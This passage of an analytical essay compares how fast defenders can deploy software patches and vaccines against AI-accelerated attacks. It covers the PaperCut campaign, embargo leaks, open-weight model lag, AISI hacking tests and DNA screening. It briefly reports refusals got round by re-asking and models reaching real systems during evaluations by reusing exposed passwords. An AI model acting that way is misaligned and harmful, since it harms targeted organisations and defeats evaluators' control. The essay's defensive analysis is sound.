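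A negative average means that attackers often had the flaw first, not that they can turn a patch into an attack instantly. The project's 2026 figure may also be too low. If the project groups flaws by date of disclosure, that figure can't yet include flaws that attackers will first use a year later. But the longer trend is also downward. xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects estimates from the security company Mandiant, in which the typical time from patch to attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023 and minus seven in 2025. Most of that fall came before AI could do much of the work of developing attacks.

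Google's researchers still saw attackers exploit only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Most of the rest may be useless to attackers, in which case defenders can safely leave many of them for later. Or attackers may lack the time to try them, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* supposes, in which case AI would help them exploit more. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the figure doesn't show how much each one contributes.

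### What is still open on the fourth day

In early 2026, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days after it was published, and five more groups were within seven days.

To see what four days means for defenders, suppose that each unpatched system is equally likely to get its patch on any given day. If half of the systems have the patch after h days, the share still open after t days is:

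0.5^(t/h)

| Half of systems patched after | Open on day 4 | Open on day 7 | Average days of exposure after day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 94% | 89% | 58 |
| 9 days | 73% | 58% | 9.5 |
| 3 days | 40% | 20% | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 6% | 1% | 0.1 |

The last column averages over all systems, including those already patched by day 4. Shortening the time to patch half of the systems from 43 days to three reduces the number still open on day 4 by somewhat more than half, but it reduces the total exposure after that day by 97 percent. Faster patching therefore helps most against attackers who work through their targets slowly. Against an attacker who can hit every open system on day 4, only the share still open matters, and defenders would have to patch half of the systems within about 22 hours to get that share down to 5 percent.

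The 43-day row is hypothetical because Verizon's median measures something else. Real patching also starts quickly and then slows down. A constant rate with a nine-day half-time would leave 12 percent of systems open after 28 days, but 35 percent were still open in Abbasi's data. A more direct figure for the first week comes from Verizon's full report, which, according to runZero, finds that organizations at their very best fix 30 to 40 percent of cases within a week of detecting them. At a constant rate within that week, 75 to 82 percent would still be open on day 4.

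Verizon's analysts suggest that this may be something like a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that more effort won't overcome. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four years of data. The limit may hold for organizations in which people evaluate, schedule and approve each patch, but the data don't show that those steps are necessary.

### PaperCut

PaperCut, the maker of the print-management program mentioned earlier, published an urgent warning on August 27, 2026. Attackers were already using the flaws by then, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026). PaperCut released an emergency patch within about a day, but researchers at the security company watchTowr found that attackers could get around it, so PaperCut released another.

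GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reconstructed the timing of the AI-run campaign. The attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, started with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on Monday, August 31, and broke into the first victim's system at 18:39. The full campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. It reached 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of the day it had reached more than 223 systems, and by the afternoon of September 2 the total was at least 440. SC Media reports that a second security company, Blackpoint, independently observed the same campaign.

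AI's speed may have roughly doubled the number of systems open to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 study in which building a working exploit took three weeks on average. If the attacker had needed that long, the campaign would have begun in late September, nearly four weeks after the warning. At the patching pace in Qualys's data, a little over a third of the vulnerable systems would still have been unpatched by then, compared with perhaps 70 to 80 percent on September 1. This is a rough guess, because PaperCut's customers may patch faster or slower than Qualys's, and a skilled human attacker might not have needed three weeks.

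The attacker gained full control of the victim's network in only 12 of the break-ins. This took between five and 144 minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to notice and respond. The other networks weren't necessarily well defended, because the attacker hadn't yet followed up on many of them when GreyNoise last looked.

Of the 440 compromised systems, 204 belonged to schools, universities and other educational organizations. GreyNoise attributes this mainly to who buys PaperCut. But these organizations are also the kind of neglected targets that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes. An attacker with hundreds of AI agents doesn't have to decide whether each one is worth the effort.

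### Why secrecy protects less than it did

Before a patch exists, secrecy is the main protection. For a flaw that affects many products, the finder, the maintainers and some large users often agree on an embargo, a period in which they prepare fixes together and tell nobody else. If nobody leaks the flaw, the patches are ready when it becomes public.

Embargoes have long been prone to leaks. In 2017 researchers privately told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of most modern processors, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of Linux and speculated about their purpose so accurately that the companies published on January 3 instead. But making sense of those hints took expertise in processor design, so a rumor that something was wrong with memory protection was useless to most people.

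An AI agent makes such a rumor more valuable because the agent can do the expert's search. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 1,000 components and that a thorough AI search of each costs $100. Someone with no information may have to spend $100,000 without knowing whether there is a flaw to find. Someone who has heard which component is affected spends $100, and can justify repeating the search many times because they know a flaw exists. The larger the program, the more a hint saves. In the Firefox tests described earlier, the model had a much better hint than a rumor because it could read the unreleased patches.

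The length of an embargo and the number of participants then matter more. If 20 organizations know about a flaw and each has a 1 percent chance per week of leaking a hint, the chance that at least one of them does so is 33 percent over two weeks and 93 percent over 13. When hints were mostly harmless, maintainers could accept the longer period. Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines rest on the related argument that another model may find the same flaw without any hint.

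Shorter embargoes give maintainers less time to test, and a fix written in an emergency can fail, as PaperCut's first patch did. Leaving more organizations out of the embargo agreement makes leaks less likely, but those organizations then learn about the flaw at the same time as the attackers. A large cloud company might patch its systems before the flaw is published, while a hospital can only start preparing afterward.

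### A three-day limit

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and let the less dangerous ones wait. The order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, sets its shortest limit at three days. As ExecutiveGov explains, that limit applies when a flaw meets four conditions:

- the affected system is reachable from the public internet;
- attackers are known to have used the flaw;
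- they can automate the attack;
- a successful attack gives them total control.

Agencies must also check whether somebody broke in before the patch, since installing it generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already there.

Attackers use only one in 431 flaws, so it makes sense for defenders to concentrate on a few. An organization that can fix only a third of its cases in a week, the limit Verizon describes, can still choose which third. In Abbasi's data, the organizations that do best predict which flaws attackers will want and start fixing them before CISA lists them. The number of cases that defenders fixed before the listing rose by 30 percent, but their share of all cases fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent.

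The three-day limit can't prevent the first attacks, because a flaw qualifies only after someone has exploited it. If CISA had listed the BeyondTrust flaw on the fourth day and agencies had used their full three days, they would have finished on the seventh, by which time six groups were exploiting it. The limit would have worked better for PaperCut, because an agency that started on August 27 would have finished on August 30, one day before the AI campaign began. But the agency would still have been too late to stop the attacks that prompted the warning, and it might have had to install the second patch as well.

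Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to know whether they can. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, requires those services to adopt matching rules by the same date. The directive doesn't bind other organizations, though CISA "strongly encourages" them to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy. A school district with one technician won't start patching in three days just because a federal agency recommends it.

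### Letting the supplier install it

Automatic updates remove most of the waiting. Phones and browsers already update this way, as does software that suppliers run on their own servers. PaperCut sells a cloud version, but the August campaign involved programs that customers run themselves. Abbasi wants to extend automation to the rest of an organization's systems, with software confirming that a machine is vulnerable and then repairing it without human approval. Qualys sells such tools, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If human approval limits how quickly fixes are installed, hiring more approvers won't speed things up much.

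Organizations have reasons for approving updates before installing them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. In 2020 intruders who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid malicious code in its updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed those updates, and customers who were slow to update were safer.

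A supplier can limit the damage from faulty patches by updating in stages. If it sends a patch to 1 percent of machines, waits six hours and then updates the rest over the following day, a patch that crashes computers immediately does a hundredth of the damage, and nearly everyone has the fix well before the fourth day. Staging does little against malicious code that stays inactive for weeks. It also doesn't help with equipment that has to keep running, such as many industrial control systems, or equipment that no longer gets patches.

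For ordinary office software, installing patches with less testing seems worth the risk, and more so as attacks get faster. When attackers needed weeks to exploit a published flaw, a company could test each patch for ten days and lose little. If they need four hours, the company is most at risk during those ten days.

### Protection that needs no patch

Since zero-days still make up most exploited flaws in Google's data, even instant patching would come too late for many first attacks. Some protections work whether or not anyone knows about the flaw. An attacker scanning the internet can't connect to a print server that only the office network can reach. In the PaperCut campaign, a web firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches the server, blocked at least one attempt. Separating networks can keep an intruder on the print server from reaching the payroll system.

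These measures also help against attacks that involve no software flaw. runZero points out that if 31 percent of breaches start with a flaw, the other 69 percent start some other way, including through stolen passwords and phone calls that deceive employees. Patching every flaw on the first day would not prevent those breaches.

Protections that need no invention can still take a long time to deploy. Verizon looked at how suppliers and other companies that organizations rely on secured their cloud accounts. Only 23 percent of these companies had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. These problems could be fixed by changing settings, without waiting for a patch, but the people who had to do it often had other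 work.

The PaperCut attacker gained full control of some networks through a pair of flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched. Faster AI research would not have improved those victims' defenses, because the fix was almost five years old. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives good reason to expect many more organizations like them. Their best hope may be to maintain less, by retiring old servers or paying a supplier to run them, though that costs money up front and makes them depend on how well the supplier does the job.

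## Whether early access to AI models gives defenders enough time

Organizations that patch slowly would be safer if attackers got each new AI capability later than defenders did. AI companies try to arrange this through staged release. A company first gives a new model to a few organizations that maintain important software, then to security professionals whose identity and purpose it has checked, and finally to everyone, with safeguards that block requests for help with attacks. The head start ends no later than when somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it.

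### From restricted to open in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April but kept it from the public. It explained in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It then started a program that lifts some safeguards on its public models for verified security professionals. According to The Next Web, in August Anthropic also began letting business customers have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan their code. These customers receive only the model's findings and suggested fixes, so they can't ask it to write an exploit.

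Other developers were close behind:

| 2026 | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes to selected partners; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it within weeks | – |
| June | Claude Fable 5 becomes publicly available | GLM-5.2, about as good at hacking as closed models from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| July | – | Kimi K3, about as capable overall as the best public model of late April |
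| August | Business customers get Mythos 5's findings | GLM-5.3, the model that built the Firefox exploits |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as capable overall as Claude Fable 5.1, released September 1 |

Kimi K3 may have been the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index to when the open-weight model's weights were released. For Kimi K3 the gap was 95 days. Its developer had said it would release the weights at the end of July, so the matching closed model dates from late April and was probably GPT-5.5. If Kimi K3 is as good at hacking as its general score suggests, the defenders' head start that began in April lasted between three and four months.

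### How far behind open-weight models are

General scores may be a poor guide to hacking ability. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

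| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |

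Timing explains part of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, so 29 days later it was 93 days. The test used also matters. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

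It is also unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. By AISI's tests, the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open models released in most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would vanish in about 11 months. But Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate.

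Four months is a reasonable central estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, though anything from two to ten months fits some of the evidence. Defenders with early access get somewhat longer, because most measures of this lag count from the closed model's public release. If partners get a model two months before its public release and open-weight models trail that release by four months, the partners have a six-month head start.

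Once open-weight models catch up, attackers may also be able to afford many more attempts. AISI estimates that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

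### A hardened network falls

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The target was a small, weakly defended network, and the designers had planted a route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder test on a new simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route.

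*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

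The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which means that, at 95 percent confidence, its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent. But the conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that public users face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

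For a large company, the missing security team is probably the most important of these differences, because the company's staff would have had hours to notice most of these break-ins. A school with nobody on duty overnight wouldn't have noticed them. The safeguards matter only until open-weight models catch up. If those models keep trailing by four to seven months in hacking ability, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the largest recent jumps.

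### The attacks that have already increased

Real attacks have been much less sophisticated. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open-weight models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

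The rise began about five months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, roughly when the estimated lags would predict. However, the NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get, so the timing doesn't necessarily mean that the head start had run out. The tools only made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. For example, an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

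Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. So while selected defenders were using their early access to find unknown flaws, the attacks that increased came through known weaknesses in other organizations. The NCSC may be missing quieter attacks, though. It notes that current frameworks are easy to detect but future ones may not be.

### Who gets the head start

Anthropic's partners included companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco, which already had skilled security teams. Giving them a better model does not directly help a hospital with an old server. The usual reply is that the hospital runs the partners' software, so when the partners fix a flaw, it is fixed for everyone. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot case, in which one capable contributor is enough.

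The reply holds for software that a partner runs on its own servers. For other software, customers have to install the patch, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release after it began using Mythos Preview. Customers who haven't installed those patches may lose their head start on the flaws when the patches are published, even if open-weight models are still months behind.

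Organizations outside the program also can't search their own systems with the best model. European access to Mythos came only after what The Next Web calls a standoff. Anthropic answers that publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws, and the August arrangement gives more customers the results of a stronger one. In two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to find and fix problems in AISI's own cloud systems, including a previously unknown one that let an intruder impersonate other users. However, AISI could assign engineers and security specialists to the work. Most organizations that patch late can't, and they need staff more than a better model.

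A company also can't keep an ability to itself for long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a better general model is likely to make it better at hacking too. A closed rival model doesn't end the defenders' head start, though, because its developer can monitor users and ban them. Illegal resellers weaken that control, but the developer can cut off their accounts when it finds them.

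Limiting which customers can use a model also doesn't contain it during testing. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Whether four to six months is enough depends on who has to act. A company that repairs its own code can do a lot in that time, but the overloaded volunteers who maintain much open-source software often can't. If defenders fix half of their remaining flaws every three months and no new ones appear, 40 percent remain after four months, 25 percent after six and 16 percent after eight. Two more months are clearly worth having, but they wouldn't help organizations whose backlog is growing.

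### Proposals to buy more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation. One would make a company wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, the company could use the model for other work, presumably including searching for software flaws. The government could also block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

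Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

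Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result for artificial superintelligence (ASI), and find that a 14-day waiting period would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two." If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a waiting period of almost six months. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they aren't independent.

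Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow development for many years, partly because America's lead over China is too short for America to slow down that much alone. Amodei rejects a pause. Their dispute is mainly about losing control of very capable AI. Four months may be far too short to solve that problem, but for people repairing software, it would be as long as the estimated lag of open-weight models.

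But a delay for leading companies doesn't necessarily lengthen the defenders' head start. Suppose a new closed model is due in January and an open-weight equivalent in May. If a waiting period moves the closed model to March and the open-weight developers keep to their schedule, the head start shrinks from four months to two. It stays at four only if the open-weight developers slow down equally, for instance because they learn from the leading models. Defenders would still gain two months before any of the closed company's customers got the new ability, but they would have less time to use it before attackers could download the open-weight model.

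Defenders would have a longer head start if open-weight models took longer to catch up with the leading closed models. According to Mozilla, the American government debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against one. An American ban would probably have achieved little on its own, because by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open-weight model is only three months behind the leading closed models, while the best American one is about six months behind.

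## How fast vaccines and other biological defenses can be deployed

A software company can do a lot with a head start of four to six months, but that is barely enough time for a vaccine's trials. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The first vaccines reached the public almost a year later, and almost another year passed before half the world had received a dose.

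### From genetic sequence to vaccination

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make a person's cells produce one of a virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Designing a vaccine of this kind largely means choosing those instructions, which scientists can do on a computer. The American company Moderna and government researchers designed one in three days.

| Stage | Date | Days since the sequence |
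|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's sequence | January 10, 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles its vaccine's design | January 13, 2020 | 3 |
| Moderna finishes a first batch for trials | February 7, 2020 | 28 |
| The first volunteer receives a dose | March 16, 2020 | 66 |
| Moderna's final trial begins, with 30,000 people | July 27, 2020 | 199 |
| Moderna announces the first results | November 16, 2020 | 311 |
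| Britain authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | December 2, 2020 | 327 |
| Britain starts vaccinating the public | December 8, 2020 | 333 |
| The United States authorizes Moderna's vaccine | December 18, 2020 | 343 |
| 56 percent of the world has had at least one dose | December 8, 2021 | 698 |

Design took less than 1 percent of the 333 days before public vaccination began. Production and delivery took longer than all the earlier stages combined and were far from finished after a year. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that by December 8, 2021, 68.8 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 50.1 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 29.8 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 3.6 percent in low-income countries. Some countries had bought more than their share of the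 supply, manufacturers failed to meet their contracts with the program that supplied poorer countries, and some doses arrived shortly before they expired.

An mRNA vaccine for Covid took three days to design because most of the invention happened before the virus appeared. Researchers had spent decades on mRNA and years on related coronaviruses, and already knew which protein to use and how to stabilize it. Instant design would have saved only those three days. But faster research could matter enormously against a virus like HIV, which scientists identified in the early 1980s and which still has no vaccine.

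### What an earlier vaccine would have been worth

Watson and colleagues estimated how many deaths Covid vaccines prevented in their first year. They simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and adjusted the transmission rate until the simulated deaths matched the real ones. Then they reran the simulation without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Using official Covid deaths, they estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives (95 percent credible interval 13.7 to 15.9 million). Because official counts miss many deaths, they also used excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million lives saved (19.1 to 20.4 million), or 63 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

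The real uncertainty is wider than these ranges. The simulation assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, but many would probably have kept restrictions for longer, so the estimates may be too high.

In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), Gregory Barnsley and colleagues used a similar model to estimate that 8.33 million fewer people (7.70 to 8.68 million) would have died by the end of 2021 if a vaccine had been available in April 2020, 100 days after the virus was sequenced. This assumes that governments would have kept the same restrictions. About 4.8 million of the lives saved would have been in lower- and middle-income countries (van Elsland, *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*).

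With enough factories to remove the supply limits and health systems able to give doses faster, the number of lives saved rises to 11.01 million (10.60 to 11.49 million), so speeding up development alone would have missed about a quarter of the possible gain. In a scenario from Barnsley and colleagues where governments use the early vaccine to lift restrictions sooner, the number of lives saved falls to 5.76 million (4.91 to 6.81 million), but countries avoid a combined 12,600 days of restrictions, or about 70 days each.

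### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, commissioned that research to support the goal it promotes in *The 100 Days Mission* of having safe and effective vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. G7 and G20 leaders have endorsed the goal. The wider mission also covers tests and treatments.

A vaccine effort counts as a success once a vaccine is ready to authorize and manufacture on a large scale, even if the public has not yet been vaccinated. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt 2022) uses the omicron variant of the coronavirus to show how far a virus can spread in 100 days. Scientists sequenced omicron on November 11, 2021. A hundred days later it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans, so a vaccine ready on day 100 would have come too late to prevent those infections.

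Even the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas," according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut funding for international health and research in 2025, and the United States closed programs developing new Covid vaccines and antiviral drugs. Countries adopted a World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement in May 2025, but by January 2026 they couldn't sign it because they were still negotiating how to share pathogen samples and the resulting benefits. The Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

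Getting samples is a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one, because developers need material from patients to check that a new test works. In a 2025 assessment, more than 90 percent of the people consulted called access to samples a critical constraint. Better AI wouldn't remove that constraint. The Secretariat also warns that the arrangements for acting quickly in an emergency still haven't been tested enough.

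### Which stages AI can shorten

AI can help most with design, which was already the fastest stage. AI may be more valuable before an outbreak. The Secretariat suggests using it between pandemics to build libraries of vaccine candidates, so developers don't start from nothing when a virus appears. CEPI is building a system that will connect data from virus surveillance, trials and regulatory filings to find promising candidates sooner. VaxSeer, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose better flu strains for vaccines than the WHO did in nine of ten past seasons.

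Researchers still have to test the designs. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins often don't work as intended, though AI is also speeding up the cycle of design and testing. In 2025, scientists at Stanford used a team of AI agents to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against newer variants of the coronavirus. Two looked especially promising in laboratory tests. That is a good result when a test takes days, but nobody could run clinical trials on that many candidates.

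Clinical trials are slow partly because researchers must wait for volunteers to become infected. If 15,000 people in a trial receive a placebo and 0.1 percent of them fall ill each week, researchers will collect 90 cases in six weeks, at 15 a week. If AI forecasts help them choose places where the virus spreads twice as fast, collecting the same number takes three weeks.

Watching for side effects is much harder to speed up. In 2020 American regulators wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose, and Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart. The wait between doses and the follow-up together take about 88 days. If AI had made the rest of Moderna's 343-day process ten times faster, authorization would still have taken 114 days, making the whole process only three times faster.

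Even two months of observation can't reveal every danger. If none of 15,000 vaccinated volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000. The AstraZeneca vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one or two recipients in 100,000, and doctors recognized it only in March 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine. AI might spot such a pattern sooner in medical records, but only after many people have been vaccinated.

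Developers can make vaccines available sooner by doing some of the testing before an outbreak. Manufacturers update flu vaccines every year without a large new trial, because regulators already know how that type of vaccine behaves. If developers have already tested a vaccine against one member of a virus family, regulators may need much less evidence for a version against another. Esvelt also proposes starting trials among the contacts of known cases as soon as an outbreak begins, which could protect people while researchers collect data.

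Production can speed up too. Pfizer at first needed about 110 days to make a batch of its Covid vaccine, longer than the 100-day target, and in early 2021 it expected to cut that to about 60. AI could help find further improvements, but it helps less with shortages of glass vials, filling machines, freezers or nurses, at least until robots can supply much of the missing equipment and labor.

### People who don't want the vaccine

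Once a country has enough doses, the pace of vaccination depends on whether people want them. Every American adult could get a Covid vaccine from April 2021. Two years later, 81 percent of Americans had received at least one dose and about 70 percent had completed the first course, but only 17 percent had taken the updated booster. The Secretariat still lists vaccine hesitancy as a significant barrier to its mission.

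Developing vaccines faster could lead more people to refuse them. Many people who refused Covid vaccines thought developers had rushed them, and a vaccine authorized after 100 days would have less evidence from trials. A deadlier disease would probably make people more willing to get vaccinated, but perhaps only after they had seen others die.

A vaccine can save many lives even when uptake is incomplete. Watson and colleagues attribute 79 percent of the deaths averted by Covid vaccines to the direct protection of vaccinated people, and the rest to reduced spread and less crowded hospitals. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on a country reaching the immunity threshold described earlier. In Hirshleifer's terms, Covid vaccination was much closer to a summation good than to a weakest-link good.

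### Does biology favor attackers?

Bengio and colleagues cite *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, for an offensive advantage in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes the study as identifying four differences that favor attackers. Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines. Attacks cost much less than defenses. Attackers can choose one pathogen, time and place, while defenders must prepare for all of them. Attackers can also fail repeatedly, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic.

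Defenders have the advantage in money, laboratories and access to knowledge, partly because they can work openly. Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that these advantages aren't enough, because AI that designs proteins helps vaccine developers and people trying to make a disease worse about equally, so the other differences between the two sides still leave attackers ahead. This is the case considered at the start, in which invention speeds up equally for both sides and deployment decides the outcome.

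The usual reply is that attackers face slow laboratory work too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained virologist, but its biological weapons killed nobody despite several years of work. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures as serious obstacles for novices. Early experiments found that AI gave novices little or no help with related but harmless tasks, but a more recent one found that it helped substantially. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the lead author on a RAND roadmap about AI and biological weapons said in August 2026 that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

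These obstacles may not last. According to Esvelt, other laboratories have typically reproduced a leading laboratory's advance in biotechnology after a year, undergraduates after about five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. AI guidance could shorten those times.

Slow laboratory work makes attacks rarer, but defenders have no reason to hurry while an attacker prepares in secret. They can start vaccine trials and production only after they find the pathogen, so the attacker's slow work gives them extra time only if they detect the preparations or build protections that work whichever pathogen is used.

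### Screening DNA orders

Controlling the materials attackers need can slow them down. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Bengio and colleagues list this screening among the main technical safeguards against biological weapons. It may be easier to enforce than limits on software. A survey they cite found that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

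Esvelt estimates that universal, secure screening could reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. In the earlier example with invented numbers, cutting the number of capable people from ten million to 100,000 would lower the yearly chance of an attempt from 63 percent to 1 percent. However, screening would do little against a well-funded state program.

Screening is also quick to update. If the companies all rely on a central service, its operators can add a newly discovered danger for every customer at once. Scientists who discover a threat could report it privately to the operators instead of publicizing it. Esvelt co-founded an organization that offers such a service for free, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

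The difficult part of screening DNA orders is getting every supplier to do it. In 2022, members of an industry group that screens orders supplied about 80 percent of the world market, but membership was voluntary and nobody regularly checked that members met the standard. Because a malicious customer needs only one supplier, this coverage may provide much less than 80 percent of the protection. Esvelt therefore wants governments to make screening compulsory, including for machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves. A law would take time to pass and enforce, but companies could comply without a scientific breakthrough.

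### Defenses that don't depend on the pathogen

**Wastewater.** Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, even if nobody has seen it before. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at airports might cost only tens of millions. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means finding it when about 25 times fewer people are infected. The method needs no vaccine or new medical device, but it provides only a warning, so it helps only if people have a way to respond.

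Esvelt would give highly protective respirators to the roughly 10 percent of Americans, about 34 million people, who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going. At an assumed $100 each, the respirators would cost $3.4 billion. Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the start of the Second World War, so distribution on that scale is possible when a government prepares for it.

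Esvelt estimates that someone in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a powered respirator with a good filter would reduce this to between one and six. Even a single unit may be enough to infect someone. Workers also have to wear the respirator all day, so Esvelt thinks comfort matters as much as filtration. Engineers still have to develop a design that is both comfortable and protective enough.

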